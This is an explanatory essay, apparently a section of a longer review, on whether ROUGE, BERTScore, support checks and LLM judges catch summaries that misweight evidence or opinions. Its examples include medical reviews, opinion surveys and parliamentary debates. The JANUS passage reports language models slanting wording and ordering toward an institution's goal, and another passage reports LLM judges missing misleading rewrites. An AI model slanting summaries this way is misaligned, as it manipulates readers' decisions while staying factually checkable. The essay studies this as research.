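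GPT-4 had both the highest F1, at 0.63, and the highest ROUGE-1, at 0.273, unlike in the film result. For the other programs, ROUGE-1 was almost no help in predicting F1. Flan-T5-XL had one of the highest ROUGE-1 scores, 0.268, but the second-lowest F1, 0.49. The much smaller Flan-T5-Small had by far the lowest ROUGE-1, 0.081, but the fourth-highest F1, 0.55. Across all 14 programs, the Spearman correlation between ROUGE-1 and F1 was only 0.07, although a moderate relationship would probably not show up with a judge this crude.

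Choosing among drafts helped here too. The researchers took a majority vote of the individual trials and kept a draft that agreed with it, or published no summary if none of the five drafts did. PRIMERA's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.62, and it gave no summary for 28% of the reviews. Its ROUGE-1 on the rest was 0.251, compared with 0.253 before.

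## Do the metrics notice when evidence or opinions are weighed wrongly?

On Cochrane's reviews, ROUGE-1 scores had almost no relation to whether a program's summaries reported the right finding, but the findings were judged by software that made many mistakes. Human annotators give firmer evidence. Medical reviews are a hard case because the studies they combine often disagree. If 10 trials of a drug found a benefit and 20 found none, a summary that covers only the 10 can describe each of them accurately and still mislead readers about the drug. If it then concludes that the drug works, the distorted emphasis has led to a false statement.

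### Right topic, wrong conclusion

For *MS²*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) collected 20,000 medical reviews and the 470,000 studies the reviews cover. They used software to classify what each study and review found about a treatment, and only 53.8% of the studies' classifications matched their review's. Some mismatches will be software errors, but many are real disagreements. For example, some trials found that chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery extended survival, while others found no benefit.

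DeYoung's group trained the language model BART to write a review's conclusion from the abstracts of its studies. Annotators compared BART's conclusion with the published one for 150 reviews, dropping 17 whose published conclusion did not say whether the treatment worked. The two conclusions agreed on the direction of effect in 67 of the remaining 133 reviews (50%). Always reporting a positive effect would have matched the published conclusion in 82 (62%).

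The errors often made the evidence look stronger than it was. In 39 reviews, the published conclusion was that there was too little evidence to judge. BART's summaries described a positive effect for 19 of these and insufficient evidence for only five.

BART's summaries averaged 27.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 20.8 on ROUGE-L. The first score is close to T5's ROUGE-1 on Yelp reviews, and the second is close to the ROUGE-L between researchers' descriptions of the same paper. Scores from different collections are only roughly comparable, but a developer could not tell from BART's scores that half the conclusions had the wrong direction. DeYoung and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would compare the ROUGE scores of the 67 summaries that matched with those of the 66 that did not.

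### Six systems judged by people and by metrics

A later study did compare the scores with human judgements of this kind. In 2022, research teams competed to build programs that write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the trials, and the organisers ranked the entries by ROUGE, BERTScore and a third metric. For *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023), two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries from five of the entries and a baseline program with the published conclusions.

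The annotators answered eight questions about each pair of texts. One was about whether the machine's summary was fluent, and three were about whether it concerned the same patients, treatment and outcome as the published conclusion. The other four were about the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim in each text. The researchers turned the answers into four scores and correlated them with the metrics across individual summaries.

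| Annotators' score | ROUGE | BERTScore | PIO-Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| Same patients, treatment and outcome | −0.010 | 0.022 | 0.358 |
| Same direction of effect | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Same strength of claim | −0.035 | −0.033 | 0.050 |

With 597 summaries, the sampling error is about ±0.08, so ROUGE and BERTScore had at most a very weak relation to any of the four. Careless annotation cannot explain the result for direction, because annotators' agreement on direction was 0.85 for the published conclusions and 0.78 for the machine-written ones, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the strength of the published claims was only 0.30, so the last row is weaker evidence.

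PIO-Overlap, which the researchers designed, extracts the patients, treatments and outcomes from both texts and counts the matches. Its results show that a formula can predict at least one of the annotators' scores. The direction of effect was harder to measure. Even the contest's third metric, which was designed to compare it, had a correlation of only 0.06 with the annotators' scores, though with the correct sign.

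Wang's group also asked five raters which summary in each pair "more accurately reflects the content" of the published conclusion. The researchers combined the raters' 452 choices into one ranking. The table compares this ranking with three others, using the average of three ROUGE versions for the ROUGE ranking. The last column gives the share of each system's summaries that contained that system's most repeated eight-word phrase.

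| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Direction of effect | Raters' choices | Most repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 18.7% |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 65.1% |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 22.8% |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9.4% |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 55.5% |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 59.1% |

For six systems, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − *D* ÷ 35, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The ROUGE and rater rankings differ by 4, 1, 0, 0, 4 and 1 places, so *D* is 34 and the coefficient is 0.03. The coefficient for BERTScore is −0.20, mostly because SciSpace ranked first on BERTScore and last with the raters. When the metrics are compared with the ranking for direction of effect, the coefficients are −0.26 for ROUGE and −0.14 for BERTScore.

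None of these four coefficients is distinguishable from zero, because with six systems a coefficient has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out just SciSpace raises the coefficient with the raters' choices to 0.40 for both metrics. The contest's leaderboard, which covered the full test set and averaged the scores differently, ranked SciSpace last on BERTScore instead of first. Using the leaderboard's BERTScore ranks raises the coefficient with the raters' choices to 0.77, but the coefficient with direction of effect is still −0.26. The results for individual summaries are therefore much better evidence than the rankings.

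The raters' choices are also a doubtful standard for how well a summary weighs evidence. Their ranking has a coefficient of 0.71 with the fluency ranking but only 0.03 with the ranking for direction of effect. These figures are rough too, but they suggest that people comparing two medical summaries may pay more attention to how well the summaries read than to whether the treatment worked. A metric could therefore match the raters' choices perfectly and still miss a wrong conclusion.

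### The same verdict for every review

The last column of the table helps explain how a system can score well on ROUGE but badly on direction. For most of the systems, the most common phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". The three systems that repeated their most common phrase in more than half of their summaries ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on direction, while the three that repeated theirs least ranked first, second and third. In the published conclusions, no eight-word phrase appeared in more than 1.5% of the texts.

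Wang and colleagues traced up to 90% of the long repeated phrases to conclusions in the systems' training data, and almost none to the trials being summarised. A system that relies on a stock sentence states the same conclusion whatever the trials found. ROUGE and BERTScore cannot detect this because they compare each summary only with its own reference. The stock sentence may even raise each score slightly, since words like "evidence" and "insufficient" are common in these conclusions.

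The annotators saw the published conclusion but not the trials, so "same direction" means the same direction as the reference. This should have helped the metrics, which also compare summaries with the reference. ROUGE-1 agreed very closely with people who compared news summaries with a reference, yet it failed here on a similar task. One likely reason is that a medical conclusion often depends on one or two words, such as "no" or "insufficient", just as the clinic summary depends on "most" and "a few". The design would also have penalized a system that weighed the trials sensibly but differently from Cochrane's reviewers. The systems were far less accurate than human reviewers, and current models might give different results.

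### Claims that are broader than the evidence

A summary can get the direction right and still overstate the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten language models, since superseded, on 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a claim:

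- It drops the limits on who the finding applies to, so that a result about particular patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes a standing fact.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

In one trial, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary has the right drug, patients and outcome, but it omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

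For 100 medical abstracts, the table shows the share of summaries that made a broad claim where the abstract had not. One prompt asked for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

For three of the four models, asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely. Short summaries can avoid this problem, since the professional summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by experts for doctors, did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they made broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the professional ones.

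These rates overstate how often a reader would be misled. Even a change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts, and many readers would not notice it. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original text as the standard without judging whether the broader claim was justified.

They did not calculate ROUGE or BERTScore, and nobody appears to have tested either metric against such labels. The nearest evidence is the strength-of-claim scores in the medical study, where both correlations were slightly below zero and the annotators often disagreed.

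ROUGE's behavior can be predicted from its formula. "Patients praise the new clinic, but a few complain about long waits" broadens the clinic reference by dropping "most" and using the present tense. It scores 0.80 on ROUGE-1. Stemming raises the score to 0.96 because it removes the difference in tense, and the missing "most" lowers the score by only 0.04. Even "Patients should choose the new clinic", a recommendation that the survey cannot support, scores 0.42. The balanced summary A scores far lower, with or without stemming.

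BERTScore would probably change little too, since different tenses of a verb have similar meanings and appear in similar contexts. Baral's test of small edits to legal sentences also suggests this.

### Whose opinions reach the summary

Opinions can be weighed wrongly too, though a minority view is seldom simply wrong. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) evaluates summaries by asking the people whose views they are meant to convey, instead of comparing them with a reference. The researchers asked 300 Americans to write an opinion on each of ten public questions, such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, which gave 3,000 opinions. Five language models summarised subsets of them, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and then rated a summary on four qualities, including representativeness, which was how far the summary reflected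 the rater's perspective.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict the ratings. It reads one opinion and one summary and gives a score from 0 to 1, so they could score a summary against every opinion that went into it. They then used the model to evaluate summaries by 18 language models.

The researchers compared minority and majority opinions separately because an average over all the opinions could hide the fault they were looking for. Suppose each patient in the clinic survey gave a summary 1 if it included their view and 0 if not. Summary C, which reports only the praise, would average 0.90, and summary B, which reports only the complaints, would average 0.10. The 0.90 looks excellent, although summary C leaves out the view of every patient who complained.

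They identified minorities in two ways, using 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes got representativeness scores up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions whose embeddings were unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 for unusual opinions and 0.001 for groups chosen at random.

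The two methods picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%. Some who felt they were in a minority held common views but expressed them with uncertainty. Other participants made an unusual argument without realising it was unusual, such as one who thought that tariffs would restart conversations about race.

A lower score for minority opinions does not prove that a summary is unfair. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to how many people hold it will cover a rare opinion in less detail than a common one, and people who hold the rare opinion may reasonably feel less well represented. The scoring model is also imperfect, since its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness was 0.47 on the ten questions and 0.20 on two new ones. It may give an unusual opinion a low score partly because the opinion's wording differs from that of most summaries.

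*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* does not compare its scores with ROUGE or BERTScore. Its dataset contains opinions and ratings but no human-written summaries, so someone would have to write reference summaries before calculating either metric in the usual way.

### Measuring each group's share

In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reject ROUGE and BERTScore as measures of fairness between groups, partly because a reference can favour one group. They instead estimate how much of the summary comes from each group and compare this with the group's share of the source. They call a summary unfair if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the source. In the clinic survey, at least 72% of the summary would have to come from the satisfied patients and at least 8% from those who complained.

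They also measure the size of the shortfall by adding up how far each under-represented group falls short and dividing by the number of groups. Summary B gives no space to the 90% who were happy, so it scores 0.9 ÷ 2, or 0.45, where 0 is perfect. Summary C scores 0.1 ÷ 2, or 0.05. This ranks the two omissions correctly, which ROUGE-1 did not.

But the method has trouble with words like "most" and "a few". The clinic reference gives only 46% of its words to the praise, so by a simple word count it fails the 72% test, with a shortfall of 0.22. The misleading version with "some" and "others" would get almost the same result.

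One version of the method uses BERTScore to compare the summary with each group's part of the source. It converts the scores into shares by computing e^(*s* ÷ 0.1) for each score *s* and dividing by the total. With two groups, a 90 to 10 split requires BERTScores that differ by 0.22. Raw scores for unrelated English sentences average about 0.83 with the recommended model, only 0.17 below a perfect match. If the method used raw scores like these, even a completely one-sided summary would seldom appear more than about 85% one-sided. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that their measures agree with human judgements of fairness.

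By their standard, 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, and the human-written references often failed as well.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured ROUGE-1, BERTScore and fairness while pruning three small language models, which means deleting some of their parameters so that they need less computation. The best pruning method largely preserved ROUGE-1 and BERTScore even with half the parameters gone, except when Google's Gemma summarised reviews. Across the methods, fairness generally declined with more pruning. A developer who checked only ROUGE and BERTScore could therefore approve a pruned model without noticing that it represented opinions less evenly.

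The evidence is indirect because the similarity and fairness scores come from different summaries. The researchers measured similarity on texts that had references and fairness on a separate set of tweets and reviews. Three of the four fairness measures come from Zhang's group and use BERTScore as one component.

### Direct tests on viewpoints

No published study appears to have tested whether ROUGE or BERTScore, calculated against a human reference, falls when a summary of real opinions omits a minority view. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) uses both metrics to check whether summaries follow the life stories of some demographic groups more closely than others, but it does not test the metrics themselves. Existing tests compare summaries with the source or use invented examples.

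The summaries of political opinion that Ri and colleagues built are the most useful of these. Only the recall versions of ROUGE-L and BERTScore were good at detecting missing arguments in them. Recall was worse than guessing at choosing the summary with the smaller share of opposing or reversed arguments, with ROUGE-L right 39% of the time and BERTScore 42%. Precision did better on that task, at 71% and 66%, but was close to chance at detecting missing arguments, at 44% and 51%. A developer would need both figures, because one number cannot show whether a summary left out an argument or added one from the other side.

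The researchers also used ROUGE, averaging precision and recall, to choose the best of several drafts. These summaries scored worse than those chosen by a language model that graded coverage and faithfulness. But the scores came from automatic measures, and one of these also used a language model to grade coverage, so it probably favoured the drafts that a language model had picked.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) made up a debate in which one speaker supports spending money on doughnuts, another calls it a waste, and a third would prefer pastries. They scored four summaries against the debate itself.

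| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close to the original wording | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| First two speakers' opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Third speaker left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ROUGE and BERTScore both gave the accurate paraphrase the lowest score, below the summary that left out a speaker and the one that swapped two people's opinions. This repeats the clinic result, this time with real BERTScores. The test used only one three-sentence debate, so the size of the gaps means little.

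For the last column, a language model extracted what the summary attributed to each speaker. The researchers compared each extract with that person's own words using BERTScore and averaged the results. Leaving out a speaker now lowers the score a great deal, because there is nothing to compare with that person's speech. The paraphrase now scores higher than both faulty summaries, but its score is still much closer to theirs than to the faithful summary's.

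Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 machine summaries of 50 debates in the European Parliament. How well a summary represented speakers depended on when they spoke. Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 left out many who spoke in the middle. Speakers of languages other than English generally fared worse, and members of left-of-centre parties fared better. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results in stages reduced the bias from speaking order, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce it significantly.

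## Do checks against the source do better?

Comparing a summary with its source avoids relying on a reference, which can be very bad. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as references for two public collections of medical consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts.

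### Checking each statement for support

Factual-consistency metrics estimate whether the source supports a summary's claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort them into four types. One type, which includes QuestEval, uses questions and answers. Another uses a model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another. A third uses a model trained specifically to score summaries against sources, and the newest type prompts a general language model for a score.

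The simplest such metric splits the summary into statements and reports the share that the source supports. Summaries B and C of the clinic survey each make one true statement, so each scores 1 out of 1. The score is a kind of precision, so omissions cannot lower it.

These metrics can catch false claims that ROUGE misses, which is an important improvement. The false reversal, "A few patients praised the new clinic, but most complained about long waits", got a perfect ROUGE-1 score, but a support check that worked properly would give it 0 out of 2.

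Ramprasad and Wallace found in 2024 that metrics that check a summary against its source were often unreliable. They trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as shared words, and called a summary "hard" when the classifier was confidently wrong about it. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. Most also gave a faulty summary a higher score when the researchers added a random sentence from the source, and this often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. Adding true but minor details could therefore improve a summary's score. Prompting GPT-4o-mini was the most robust method, although the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, in about 3% of cases it preferred a summary that the source did not support, compared with 0.2% otherwise.

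Newer models are better at the basic task, but their accuracy varies. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language models' verdicts with a human annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The least accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed on up to 29%. Even a model that made no mistakes would pass B and C.

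### Measuring the same property in both texts

A more direct method is to choose a property such as tone or balance, measure it in the source and in the summary, and take the difference. SentiBias did this with sentiment. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, provide a formula for emphasis:

balance = (*T*⁺ − *T*⁻) ÷ (*T*⁺ + *T*⁻)

Here *T*⁺ is the amount of text about favourable facts and *T*⁻ the amount about unfavourable ones. The result runs from −1 (all unfavourable) to 1 (all favourable). If every patient in the clinic survey wrote a comment of the same length, the source's balance would be (90 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.80.

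The table applies the formula to the clinic summaries, using word counts. The last column uses made-up estimates to illustrate another possible measure, in which people read only the summary and estimate how many of 100 patients praised the clinic.

| Summary | Statements supported | Balance of words | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (balanced, own words) | 2 of 2 | 0 | 85 |
| B (complaint only) | 1 of 1 | −1 | 20 |
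| C (praise only) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 90 |
| "Some patients praised… but others complained…" | 2 of 2 | 0 | 50 |
| "A few patients praised… but most complained…" | 0 of 2 | 0.08 | 15 |

B's balance of words is the furthest from the source's 0.80, as it should be. But C's is the closest, and the false reversal's is slightly closer than A's, because the formula counts words and doesn't account for what "most" and "a few" mean.

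Giannouris and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing a summary with a neutral summary by the same model instead of with the source. The clinic reference has a balance of −0.08. If it serves as the neutral summary, A is 0.08 away, B is 0.92 away and C is 1.08 away, so the measure flags both one-sided summaries and passes the balanced one. It still passes the even-split version, which has the same word counts as A.

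The readers' estimates would catch B and the even split, since 20 and 50 are far from 90. They would miss C, because a reader of "Most patients praised the new clinic" can guess the number correctly without learning that anyone had to wait. Catching C would take a second question, about what the unhappy patients disliked, because each measure detects only the kind of distortion it was designed to detect.

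*JANUS* measures five kinds of distortion, and its results show why measuring only one would not have been enough. The researchers invented 160 decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The selection of facts hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B shifted most towards favourable facts, by the equivalent of about one fact in every ten summaries, and GPT-5.4's average shift was zero.

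The wording and order changed much more. A language model scored each mention of a fact as 1 if its wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30 in all twelve configurations. For GPT-5.4 it rose by 0.20, equivalent to one neutral mention in five becoming favourable. All twelve also tended to move favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones. Checking the summaries against a list of facts would have shown almost no difference between the two sets. However, the method measures only the change from the neutral summary, so it cannot detect a slant that both summaries share.

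### Changes of sentiment and position

The two measures that Alessa and colleagues used on interviews and product reviews are examples of this direct method. Their score for changed sentiment is

*φ* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ I(*c* ≠ *s*)

where *n* is the number of summaries, *c* is the sentiment label of a source, *s* is the label of its summary, and I is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A classifier would probably label the clinic survey positive, A and C positive, B negative and the even split neutral. Two of the four summaries would then have a changed label, so *φ* would be 0.5. The score catches the even split, which passed the support check, but it misses C.

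Their score for favouring the start of the source is

*ψ* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ I(*b* > *m* + 0.05)

where *b* and *m* are the summary's similarity to the first and middle thirds of the source. If the clinic's ten complaints came first in the survey, *ψ* would probably flag summary B. If they came last, it would not, because the formula ignores the final third. Peer reviewers objected to this and to the unexplained threshold of 0.05. In reply, Alessa and colleagues called the threshold a simple heuristic and explained that they left out the final third to keep a bias towards the start separate from a bias towards the end.

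*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) gives rates of 26.42% for changed sentiment and 10.12% for favouring the start in its published version, up from 21.86% and 5.94% in the preprint. At a reviewer's request, the researchers added two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, and both did worse than most of the original four. On news interviews, the sentiment label changed in 45.9% of Qwen's summaries and 41.9% of Gemma's, compared with 22% to 26% for the earlier models. Averaging all six models over the two collections gives exactly the published figures, so the increase comes from the added models, not a new method.

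Some of the measured changes are probably classifier errors. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, which matched customers' star ratings for 92% of the 500 Amazon reviews checked. If it independently mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, a summariser that never changed the tone would still appear to change it in up to 1 − 0.92², or 15%, of cases. Three of the original models had rates of 14.5% to 16% on Amazon reviews. The real effect of errors is probably smaller, because if the classifier mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way, and a star rating doesn't always match the tone of the text. Even so, small differences between models on this score mean little.

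The group's reply to a reviewer gives the most direct account of its shopping experiment, which it ran because the reviewer had complained that the study never showed an effect on decisions. Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 83.7% of summary readers said they would buy, compared with 52.3% of review readers, a relative increase of 60%. The published abstract says "32% more likely", but 32 is the gap in percentage points. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

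The reply reports a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the 31-point difference. If the two groups were of similar size, that figure would require about 700 decisions, or roughly ten from each of the 70 participants. Ten answers from one person are not independent, so the test overstates the certainty, although a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Arguments for and against in parliament

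Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measure whether a summary preserves the balance of a debate. They treat each provision of a proposed resolution as a claim and use a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide which sentences in the transcript and in the summary support it, attack it or do neither. They then compare the strength of each provision in the two texts.

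A provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument from a speech with 0.2. Two arguments for the provision, with strengths *a* and *b*, have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*, and so do two arguments against it. The provision's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack), where support and attack are the combined strengths of the arguments for and against. Suppose a debate has two arguments for a provision and two against. Each side has a combined strength of 0.36, so the provision stays at 0.5. If a summary leaves out both arguments against, the provision's strength rises to 0.68, and a contested provision looks well supported.

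The researchers tested two Claude models' summaries of two European Parliament debates. The last row of the table gives the average share of arguments about each provision that favoured it, which was 0.53 in the first debate and 0.50 in the second.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
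| Support check | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Provisions on the same side of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Share of arguments in favour | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

BERTScore, calculated against the transcript, barely differed between the summaries. In the first debate, the support check gave Haiku's summary a higher score, even though it kept the balance less well. ROUGE-2 ranked Sonnet first in both debates, as the new measures did, but two debates are weak evidence in its favor.

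One provision called on the European Commission and the member states to continue a programme of better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary kept three supporting arguments and only one opposing argument, while Sonnet's kept five supporting and six opposing.

The strength scores exaggerate how much the summaries distorted the debates, because each side's total levels off as arguments are added. If each patient in the clinic survey counted as one argument, the 90 supporters would add up to almost exactly 1 and the 10 critics to 0.89, giving the clinic a strength of only 0.55. A perfectly proportional summary with nine supporters and one critic would score 0.83. A transcript with many arguments therefore tends to score near 0.5, and even a fair short summary can score far from that. The share of arguments in favour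 avoids this problem because it is 0.9 in both cases. By that measure, Sonnet's summaries were within 0.02 of the debates on average, while Haiku's leaned towards the proposals by 0.05 and 0.15.

Argument classification is also uncertain. On a test set, Haiku agreed with the human labels for 68% of argument pairs, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 76.6%.

### Language models as judges

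Developers can also give a language model the source and the summary and ask for a grade. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-4's grades with those of two experts with graduate degrees in the life sciences. The experts rated summaries of medical studies on 27 topics, checking each summary against ten of the original abstracts. GPT-4's grades correlated with theirs at 0.63 for coverage (whether the summary included each study's key claim) and at 0.55 for factuality.

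On factuality, simple comparison with the source did just as well. ROUGE-L recall and BERTScore, calculated against the sources, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.59 and 0.56, while several metrics designed to measure factuality did poorly. GPT-4 may also not have graded coverage and factuality separately. In the published table, its average grades for the two are identical in all seven settings, and so are the margins of error. Either this is a copying mistake or GPT-4 gave one overall grade twice. The experts rated factuality lower than coverage in every setting.

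Current judges are good at finding added errors and poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. They tested eight judge designs, each of which read the transcript and graded the notes. Depending on the design, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in real use, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than sound ones.

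Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point at. Rewording the question and having judges vote made no useful difference. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one is in the note did help, though it still missed most omissions. One version caught 36.9% of the flawed notes with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and another caught 24.6% with a rate of 2.7%. Applied to summary B, this procedure would list "90 of 100 patients praised the clinic" and find it missing. But it would pass the even-split summary if the list said only that patients praised the clinic. Pyramid scores have the same weakness.

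A judge can miss a misleading summary even when asked directly whether it would mislead the reader. *FACTWASH* (2026) tests the notes that AI systems save for later use, where a rewrite can turn a rumour into a plain fact. The judge was given the original and the rewritten note and asked, "would this memory mislead someone reading it later?" On notes from real software, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. A larger model missed fewer, but still missed some. The judge often justified passing a note by pointing out that it kept the core fact. The same reasoning would excuse a summary that changed "most patients" to "some patients", because it would still report that patients praised the clinic.

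More specific questions may work better. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models report statistical results, has the judge flag shifts of tone separately from shifts of fact. A response gets the tone flag if it reaches the right conclusion in language more positive or negative than a neutral restatement would use. The jury that labelled news summaries for framing was also asked a specific question, and it agreed moderately well with experts. These studies used different models and texts, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the question. *Reporting Under Pressure* also gives the judge a correct interpretation of each result, which is a kind of reference, and any slant in it would affect the verdict.

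Judges have other weaknesses that could distort a grade for emphasis. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites earlier findings that they favor longer responses and can overlook factual errors. Both could raise the grade of a long summary that dwells on one side.

### Which emphasis is right?

Every direct measure needs a rule for what the summary should do. Alessa and colleagues assumed that a summary should keep the sentiment of its source and draw evenly on all its parts. A reviewer objected that highlighting some parts "might actually represent reasonable editorial judgment". The researchers replied that they had chosen texts where this did not apply, because a summary of a customer's review should keep the customer's verdict and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who weighs the reviewers' comments for the conference, accepted the point about customer reviews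 but not the one about interviews, writing, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

The objection is strongest when a rare fact is dangerous. If one of the 100 patients had a severe allergic reaction to a disinfectant that the clinic still uses, a strictly proportional summary would give the reaction 1% of its length, less than one word at the length of the clinic reference. A responsible writer would put it first. Nearly every measure in this section would then count the better summary as distorted. Its sentiment label would probably change from positive to negative, its balance of words would move away from the source's, and the ordering score in *JANUS* would show an unfavourable fact moved to the front. The support check would pass it, but it would also pass a summary that never mentioned the reaction.

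One response is to weight facts by importance, which requires agreement on which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66. The two tests used different models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Two clinicians who later graded separate samples with the same rubric matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

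A rubric can make judges consistent, but whoever writes it still has to decide which reader the summary is for. Someone choosing a clinic needs the allergy warning first, while a manager deciding whether to hire more staff needs to know how many patients complained about the waits.
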